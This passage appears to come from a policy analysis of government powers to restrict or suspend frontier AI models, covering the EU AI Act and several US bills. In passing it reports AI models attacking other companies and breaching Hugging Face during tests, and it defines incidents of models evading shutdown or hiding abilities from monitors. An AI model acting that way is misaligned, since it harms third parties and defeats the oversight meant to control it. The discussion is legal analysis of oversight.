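The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Michael's remarks show that the government has no published limits on its power over AI. Cato says no rule states when a company has failed to cooperate, what evidence officials need or how the company can appeal, so a president could punish a developer for producing a model he considers "too woke" and call it a safety measure. Cato is right that these criteria are missing, and the secrecy of the review framework makes the problem worse. But it overstates when it says that no statute binds the executive and that companies cannot go to court. Lutnick cited two legal provisions in June, and Anthropic persuaded Lin to strike down one of the Pentagon's designations.

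The administration replies that it prefers voluntary arrangements and existing law. Kupor told Curi that the worst course would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and base rules on it that had unintended effects. In a television interview that MeriTalk reported, he pointed to product-liability and corporate-responsibility law, and said that officials would verify companies' claims and could enforce the rules. The unnamed official who said the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours in June also presented compulsion as a step taken only after persuasion failed.

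Kupor has a fair point that detailed technical rules could go out of date within months. This doesn't answer Cato, because a rule about who may threaten a developer, on what evidence and with what appeal would not become obsolete when a better model came out. Product-liability law is limited in a different way, because it mostly compensates people after a product has hurt them and gives federal officials no general power to take a dangerous model offline. If persuasion failed again, officials would probably turn back to export controls.

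## Orders against general-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers over the developers of *general-purpose models*, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission therefore does not have to use an export-control law to act against a dangerous model. The strictest rules cover models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. A model can enter that class before anyone has tested it, and its developer must then test it, report on it and reduce its risks. The Commission needs more than the classification to order a particular fix or take the model off the market.

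### How a model enters the class

According to *Article 51* in the European Commission's online text of the Act, a general-purpose model belongs in the class if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 mathematical operations to train it, a tenth of the American reporting threshold of 2023.

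Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must be about the model's capabilities. The developer has to prove its case, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support.

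The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of users is a better indication of how far a harm could spread than of whether the model is dangerous. After six months the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only with new reasons.

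Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, Article 55 requires its developer to test it, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Neither the classification nor these duties depend on a government finding that something is wrong with the model. The duties are stricter than those in SB 53, which mostly require a Californian developer to follow a plan it wrote itself. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that an exemption for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk.

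### Alerts, questions and tests

A panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Article 90, the panel can alert the office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk class. An alert must give facts and reasons. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel to support an alert, and gives the office two weeks to process a complete alert after receiving it.

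The UN panel's warning that safeguards are falling behind could not serve as an alert about a concrete risk, because it identified no model. Unlike the UN panel, the European experts can ensure that the AI Office has to decide whether to act if they identify a model.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand any information necessary to assess whether a developer is complying with the Act. It does not need to wait for an alert or suspect a violation first, much as the FTC did not need to suspect one in *Morton Salt*. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also prompt an inquiry by complaining through the Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*.

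If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate any model in the class to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert, which implies that it does not always need one. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, and must give reasons when it requests access. The AI Office can therefore begin an intrusive inspection of a model in the class with little evidence about that model.

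The Commission's evaluations can be intrusive. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rules it adopted in July, the Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to the machines that run it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the testers do. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and outside experts must be independent and keep what they see secure. The developer can object to an expert who lacks the required qualifications or independence. Testing on the developer's own machines would usually be safer than copying the weights, because leaked weights could create the danger the evaluation was meant to prevent.

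### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures where they are "necessary and appropriate". The word is milder than the power, since a developer that ignores a request risks a fine. The Commission may ask it to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and foreign developers' representatives in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
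- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The rule on reducing a risk most clearly separates the general judgment from the individual measure. A model's membership of the systemic-risk class is not enough, because the concern has to come from an evaluation of that model. The wording on withdrawal, however, contains no evidence test of its own. Read literally, the Act would require an evaluation before the Commission could demand a better filter, but not before it could order the whole model off the market. EU judges are unlikely to accept that as a general rule, though it might make sense when a developer refuses to give the evaluators access.

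Recall is meant to cover copies that customers already have, but in practice nobody can retrieve model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Commission would need to act before such a model was released, or settle for removing it from the main download sites.

Before any of this, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce the systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department about future models would fit this rule badly, because it is meant for fixing an identified risk.

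The July regulation adds a faster route. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another protected interest. It must also make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act. This condition may be easier to meet than it sounds, because a developer that has failed to reduce a serious risk has probably breached Article 55.

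A developer could challenge the interim power itself. The Commission adopted the regulation under two clauses that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. An implementing regulation may not add to the law it implements. The EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets expressly allow the Commission to order interim measures, but Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not. The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, so the regulation only sets out how to do that quickly. That is reasonable, but American agencies have lost cases with similar arguments.

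### Hearings, fines and the courts

*Article 94*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspections. Under that law, officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they take it. If the matter is too urgent for that, they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Anthropic had no such right against the Commerce Department's letter in June.

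Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives false information, refuses access or ignores a measure. The 3 per cent limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see more of the file than the company itself.

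The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can also annul an order to restrict or withdraw a model, but they review technical judgments less strictly. They check that the evidence is accurate and complete and that it supports the conclusion, but they don't decide the scientific question again themselves. Suing does not suspend the order, so the developer has to ask for a suspension separately and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage.

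### Hypothetical risks and the Pfizer case

Two principles of EU law largely determine what counts as "necessary and appropriate". *Proportionality* requires a measure to suit its aim, to be the least burdensome suitable option and not to cause harm out of proportion to its benefits. The *precautionary principle* allows officials to act against a risk before scientists have fully established it. The leading case on how the two interact is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002).

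Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in animal feed to speed up growth. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance on to bacteria in people, making related medicines useless. Nobody had proved that this happened, but in 1998 the Council, made up of the member states' ministers, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives.

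The Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that a preventive measure cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk, or "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". But officials don't have to wait for conclusive proof, or for people to fall ill, if the scientific data available at the time adequately support their concern. They must first obtain as thorough an assessment as they can from independent experts. They then make a political decision about how much risk the public should accept, and may consider how severe and reversible the harm would be. Judge Wright took a similar approach to leaded petrol in the United States.

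Pfizer's strongest point was that the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country whose concerns had led to the ban. The judges let the Council disagree because it had explained why, using parts of the committee's analysis and reports by other expert bodies. They would have ruled the ban disproportionate only if it had been manifestly inappropriate. Farmers could raise animals without the drug, and the Council had promised to review the ban. Pfizer had asked the court in 1999 to suspend the ban, but the request failed, so the ban stayed in force until the ruling, more than three years after the company sued.

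A general finding about frontier AI, such as one in the International AI Safety Report, could help the Commission meet part of this test by showing that loss of control is more than conjecture for advanced models as a class. It would not show that a particular model has the dangerous ability. Evidence about related products can sometimes make up for a lack of evidence about the product itself. In *Pfizer*, data on related antibiotics mattered because bacteria resistant to one could also resist another. Similarly, tests of Mythos 5 would be good evidence about Fable 5, because the two share an underlying model, but much weaker evidence about a rival's model.

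### An invented model from notification to withdrawal

Suppose a French company called Tarn trains a general-purpose model, Alder, with 3 × 10^25 operations. The company, the model and the test results below are invented.

| Stage | What happens | Is the general classification enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | On 1 March Tarn learns that Alder will pass the threshold, and it notifies the Commission by 15 March | Yes |
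| Rebuttal | Tarn argues that Alder trails the leading models. The Commission finds it close to them at programming and rejects the argument | Yes, unless Tarn proves an exception |
| Duties | Tarn tests Alder, adds filters against hacking and releases it in June | Yes |
| Alert | Researchers get Alder to break into a copy of a hospital's network, and 31 of 60 panel members vote for an alert | No, the panel needs reason to suspect that Alder poses a concrete risk |
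| Information request | The Commission asks for Tarn's tests of its filters | Yes, if it needs the answers to check compliance |
| Evaluation | In 100 attempts, experts get past the filters 30 times and Alder completes the break-in 12 times. The best freely available model completes it once | Nearly, but the Commission must give reasons and consult the Board |
| Mitigation | The Commission requires a better filter | No, it needs a serious and substantiated concern from the evaluation |
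| Restriction | The new filter fails, so the Commission bars Alder from working as a programming agent in the EU | No, it needs evidence that a filter will not solve the problem |
| Withdrawal | Users easily get round the restriction, and the Commission withdraws Alder | No, it needs evidence that narrower measures have failed or would fail |

The classification is enough for the Commission to examine Alder but not to order changes to it. Article 93 does not spell out the evidence needed for restriction or withdrawal, so the tests in the last two rows come from proportionality. The Commission could order withdrawal without first trying each milder measure if the evaluation showed that no filter could work and that the harm would be very large.

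If the freely available model had also completed the break-in 12 times, withdrawing Alder would have protected hospitals very little, and Tarn could have called the order disproportionate. Anthropic made much the same comparison in June.

The hardest case for the European scheme is a model that might escape its developer's control while it is being evaluated. The Commission could order interim measures if Tarn had hidden a test result or skipped its risk assessment. If Tarn had done everything the Act required and Alder was still dangerous, the Commission would have no breach on which to base them. It would have to use Article 93 directly, invoke urgency to postpone the hearing, and defend Alder's withdrawal with an unfinished evaluation as its main evidence.

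### Whether computation is a good proxy for danger

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. With better data and algorithms, a developer can get the same ability from less training. A small model can also be trained on a large model's answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections to fixed training thresholds also apply to the EU's threshold.

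The usual reply is that 10^25 is only a presumption. A developer can rebut it, the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes this necessary. The European Commission (2025) lists the threshold among the parts of the Act that it can revise. The American EPA had no such power over its greenhouse gas permit thresholds. However, the Commission has not yet changed the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the Act's text as of 27 July 2026.

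The reply works better for models above the threshold than for those below it. The developer of a large but unremarkable model can submit benchmark results and ask to leave the class. A small model with high-impact capabilities is also legally in the class, and its developer is supposed to notify the Commission. But the developer has little reason to conclude that its own model qualifies, and the Commission may not learn of the model until something goes wrong.

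In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as a first filter because officials can measure it early, often before there is a model to test. They add that compute alone should not determine what a developer has to fix. That seems right, and the Act mostly follows this approach. As with the American thresholds, the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake has to do some extra work, but the model stays on the market.

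### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. With so few people to examine models from several of the world's richest companies, the Commission has a practical reason to prefer cooperation.

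The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the "first tool of choice". The Commission planned to use its formal powers where talks were not sufficient. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them show compliance. This approach is a little like the American system of voluntary review, except that a European developer can read in advance what the Commission may do if the talks fail, and on what grounds.

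The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the 30 or so companies to the safety requests. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably more accurate. Arab 48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and noted that a request does not prove an infringement.

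The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to a report by the news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests, so the Commission had specific incidents to ask about, although Article 91 does not require any.

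Virkkunen also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Act contains no such rule, and a developer may release a model with dangerous abilities if it reduces the risks well enough. A chief executive's warning that AI might destroy humanity is a general claim, and Virkkunen suspected that such statements could be marketing. The company's test results on a named model would be much better evidence for an order.

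*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work, and that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under Article 101 or restricted a model under Article 93. Nobody yet knows how much evidence the Commission will consider "serious and substantiated", or whether the courts will agree.

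On 2 December a much narrower rule took effect. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that nobody may now sell or use AI systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum percentage for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Because legislators have already decided that this use is unacceptable, officials enforcing the ban have to show only that a particular system falls within it. They do not have to show a systemic risk or weigh the model's other capabilities.

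## Bills in Congress that would let government suspend a model

Two bills before the House would expressly allow American officials to suspend a model, a power the European Commission already has. Three of the bills' sponsors, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, had earlier questioned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the June order against Anthropic, according to Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. Both bills date from 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill, three senators have been negotiating another, and two legislators want to ban the most powerful AI permanently.

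### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the sponsors of H.R. 9925, who include three members of each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), puts developers into three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
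- A *large* frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does.
- A *very large* frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. It must also hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

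Commerce could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The law would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computation until Congress amended it.

The licensed assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This test resembles Judge Wright's formula for leaded petrol, with benefits added. Because the test compares totals, a very useful model could pass with a poor filter even if a better one would cost almost nothing. Assessors could recommend the better filter. The bill penalises a developer that refuses them access or does not respond to their report, but it sets no clear penalty for rejecting their advice.

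The Commerce Secretary would have a much stronger emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" if the model presented an *imminent catastrophic risk*. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. The power covers every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, so a company could receive an order even if no licensed assessor had examined its model.

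An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination, even without a technical assessment. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must show it all the information he relied on, prove that adequate evidence supports the order, and decide within 30 days.
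3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model offline, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. This lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only on a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. Anthropic had no such guidance in June. An order would also cover altered copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, which would make it harder to evade the order by renaming the model.

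The limits on judicial review are a serious weakness. Courts ordinarily could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If he lifted the order after eighteen days, as Lutnick did in June, a judge might never rule on whether it was lawful. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. That exception does not clearly cover a company that accepts the law as valid but says the Secretary used it to punish the company for its views. A judge might read the exception generously, because courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has shut out constitutional claims, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why the bill should explicitly allow claims of this kind.

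The definition of "imminent" is also unusual. In the phenformin case, Judge Corcoran asked whether serious harm was substantially likely before ordinary proceedings could finish. The FRONTIER Act requires "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. The Secretary could therefore argue that only the risk has to exist now, even if the disaster might be years away, which would make it easier to act against a rare but enormous harm. A developer would reply that every foreseeable risk exists now in that sense, so the word "imminent" would add nothing. Judges usually try to give each word some effect, and would probably want evidence that waiting was dangerous.

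### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security instead. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require covered companies to be able to cut off users and shut down their systems, and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would work out the detailed rules.

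The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test excludes any brand-new model, such as Fable 5, which was three days old when Lutnick acted, because it earned nothing the year before. Homeland Security could avoid this by treating all versions of Claude as one system or by changing the definition in its annual update. The wording still needs fixing, because officials usually worry most about the newest model.

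Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds:

- something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
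- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Three of these require no injury or financial loss, so officials could act after a near miss. But they could not act on a laboratory result alone, because the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act before an incident, though it would have to show much greater potential harm.

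The Kill Switch Act gives a developer less protection once officials act. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but it has no expiry date and need not state what would end it. The developer has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. If the department does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The developer can then go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. This process is weaker than the prompt hearing that surface-mine owners could get, because officials can reject a request by not answering it.

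### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico reported on a draft bill it had obtained, which Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Anthropic confirmed that day that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. If the reports are complete, help with a nerve agent or a nuclear device would not count, although both would count under the FRONTIER Act.

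Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically examine the developers. A developer could pay its evaluator if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, but Commerce could not suspend the model on its own. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explains that the department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, and that no other federal official could halt the model independently.

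Requiring a judge's approval would give the developer a neutral decision before its model was suspended, and would largely answer the prior-restraint objection. But it would delay the suspension. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but officials would need to assemble persuasive evidence in that time, perhaps about a model that only its developer understood well.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that Anthropic, which wrote the draft, would be subject to the law, and that the law's thresholds are high. Anthropic would gain protection from another order like June's and relief from some state rules, but would accept new duties, including testing, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A company spokesperson described the draft as a version of the policy framework Anthropic published in June. The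 Miami Herald reported that Anthropic asked Congress at that time not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law. Whether the draft meets that standard is open to dispute. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
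| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already happened | Foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three sources |
| Evidence | Preliminary determination, then written findings | Determination that the incident occurred | Enough to persuade a judge |
| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | Federal district judge, at Commerce's request |
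| Scope | All or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use | Steps from suspending one account to full shutdown | Release or use of a model |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit | Unclear |
| Review | Hearing within the department, then the courts after a final order | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | A judge decides before the model goes offline |
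| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | $20 million a day | Unclear |

A developer that defied an order for eighteen days, the length of the June controls, could owe up to $180 million under the FRONTIER Act or $360 million under the Kill Switch Act.

### The Senate talks and a permanent ban

Senate majority leader John Thune, a Republican, has been negotiating with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September that they wanted to put a duty of care on developers, who would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government would also be able to block the release of models it considered unsafe, and developers could challenge its decision in federal court.

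Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. A duty of care could fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act by letting officials require a better filter without first proving an emergency. What they could require would depend largely on the meaning of "reasonable", and the senators had not decided how far the power to block a release would go.

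*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election. According to Newsquawk, unnamed sources had earlier told the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic were holding up the bill.

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced a very different proposal, which would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that they define this in two ways, as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and as systems capable enough to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government.

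Under this proposal, a general finding would be enough to forbid a model. Congress would decide once that superintelligence was too dangerous, and officials would then have to show only that a particular system counted as superintelligence, not that its safeguards were inadequate or that a disaster was near.

Officials would still need evidence about each system to decide whether it belonged to the class. Current models outperform most people at some tasks and fail at others, so a developer could argue for years about whether its model matched human abilities overall. Under the definition based on domination, officials would have to show that a system could overthrow a government, which would take nearly the same evidence as proving it dangerous in the first place. A clearer test, such as a limit on training computation, would be easier to enforce but would also ban harmless models.

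### The June order under the bills

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could have acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 just as quickly if he determined that they posed an imminent catastrophic risk. He could also have limited the order to particular users. But he would have had to state a preliminary basis for the order and explain how Anthropic could get its models reinstated. Unless he judged the danger too urgent, he would also have had to give the company a chance to fix the bypass first. Formal notice would have left the two sides less room to disagree later about what officials had asked Anthropic to do.

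The bill is ambiguous about Anthropic's main defence, that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which seems to support the defence. But a separate exclusion for information that people can easily find elsewhere does not apply if the source is another general-purpose AI model. Commerce could argue from this that GPT-5.5's ability to find the same flaws was irrelevant. Without such a rule, every developer could point to its rivals and officials could restrict none of them. Congress should say whether rivals' models count.

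The FRONTIER Act would also bar all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model through any other law on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue at once over an order that broke this rule. Commerce might still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign intelligence service would obtain the model. Whether that worked would depend partly on evidence of its real motive. David Sacks's remark that the bypass made a cyber weapon workable would have helped Anthropic show that the June order was really about catastrophic risk.

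The Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the June dispute. Amazon's researchers found the bypass by testing the model, and tricking a model into helping does not necessarily cause it to pursue a goal of its own.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to ask a judge to suspend the models. It would probably have lost on the evidence either side has published. Government lawyers might have argued that a licence requirement for foreigners is not a suspension.

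### The Hugging Face breach under the bills

The July breach raises a different problem because it began in a test. OpenAI said it happened during an internal evaluation that measured models' hacking abilities by prompting them to carry out advanced attacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), and one that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Roll Call.

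Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act just after the breach became public, but the bill might not cover the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two obstacles, which are that the bill excludes structured testing and that it requires a company to offer the system to third parties. Congressional staff dated the text 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so they probably did not write it with this breach in mind.

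Homeland Security could argue that the testing exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's systems were not part of OpenAI's. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, still covered the exercise. Even if officials won that argument, they could not easily use the bill against the unreleased model. Congress could settle the testing question by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment, and could bring unreleased models under the bill by covering internal use.

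The FRONTIER Act already covers internal use. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to report the breach within 72 hours if it amounted to a "loss of control", which counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. This would close the gap in SB 53's incident rules.

A suspension would have been harder to justify than a narrow order. The breach was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, the kind of event the FRONTIER Act is meant to address, but the Secretary would have needed evidence that a similar failure could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The bill lets him limit a restriction to activity that lacks particular safeguards, so he could have stopped OpenAI from running hacking tests until it isolated them properly, while leaving GPT-5.6 Sol available to its ordinary users.

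Anthropic's draft would require developers to report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. It would also bar other officials from halting a model's internal use, which suggests a judge could halt it at Commerce's request. Anthropic's models have attacked other companies during tests, so this would matter to Anthropic as well as to OpenAI.

The Senate proposal, as Reuters described it, would let the government block a model's release. That power would not have stopped an attack by an unreleased model. A ban on developing superintelligence would apply to internal tests, but only if OpenAI's models met the definition of superintelligence.

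### Objections

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say it would protect the public without burdening small companies. Franklin, one of the sponsors, said the bill focused on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Many critics who want more regulation object to what the bill would do to state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that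 the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock had criticised similar wording in the draft from which the bill grew. His *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but said its effect on state laws made it harmful overall.

The timing makes this objection stronger. The bill gives large developers at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks but does not delay its limits on state law, so California could lose the power to enforce its existing framework rules months before any federal ones applied. But the bill does not list emergency shutdowns among the subjects closed to the states, so California's proposed power might survive, although developers would argue that it conflicted with the federal procedure.

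Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. On 19 November she published a revised summary of the proposal, which would now keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules and override weaker ones. According to Broadband Breakfast, there was still no bill text a week later, and it was unclear whether Obernolte would support the change.

In September a coalition of safety and consumer groups asked the Senate for mandatory standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The FRONTIER Act would partly meet these demands, since Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each developer would still choose the risk thresholds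 in its own.

Other critics doubt that new powers are necessary or safe. President Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate, and Reuters took this to suggest that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. The June order weakens that view, because Commerce had to stretch export law to cover a problem with a model's safeguards. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues that mandatory shutdown mechanisms would themselves be dangerous. That worry is fair if hospitals or power companies come to depend on a model, or if an attacker gains control of the switch. The Kill Switch Act would direct Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should have a backup system or an earlier version ready, but it does not specifically require protection of the switch against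 hackers.

### Prospects in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

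House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on 18 November, and their party will control the House from January, which will strengthen his position. He is also drafting a bill on AI testing, audits and disclosure that would let states set stricter rules. But any bill would also have to pass the Senate, and if Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.
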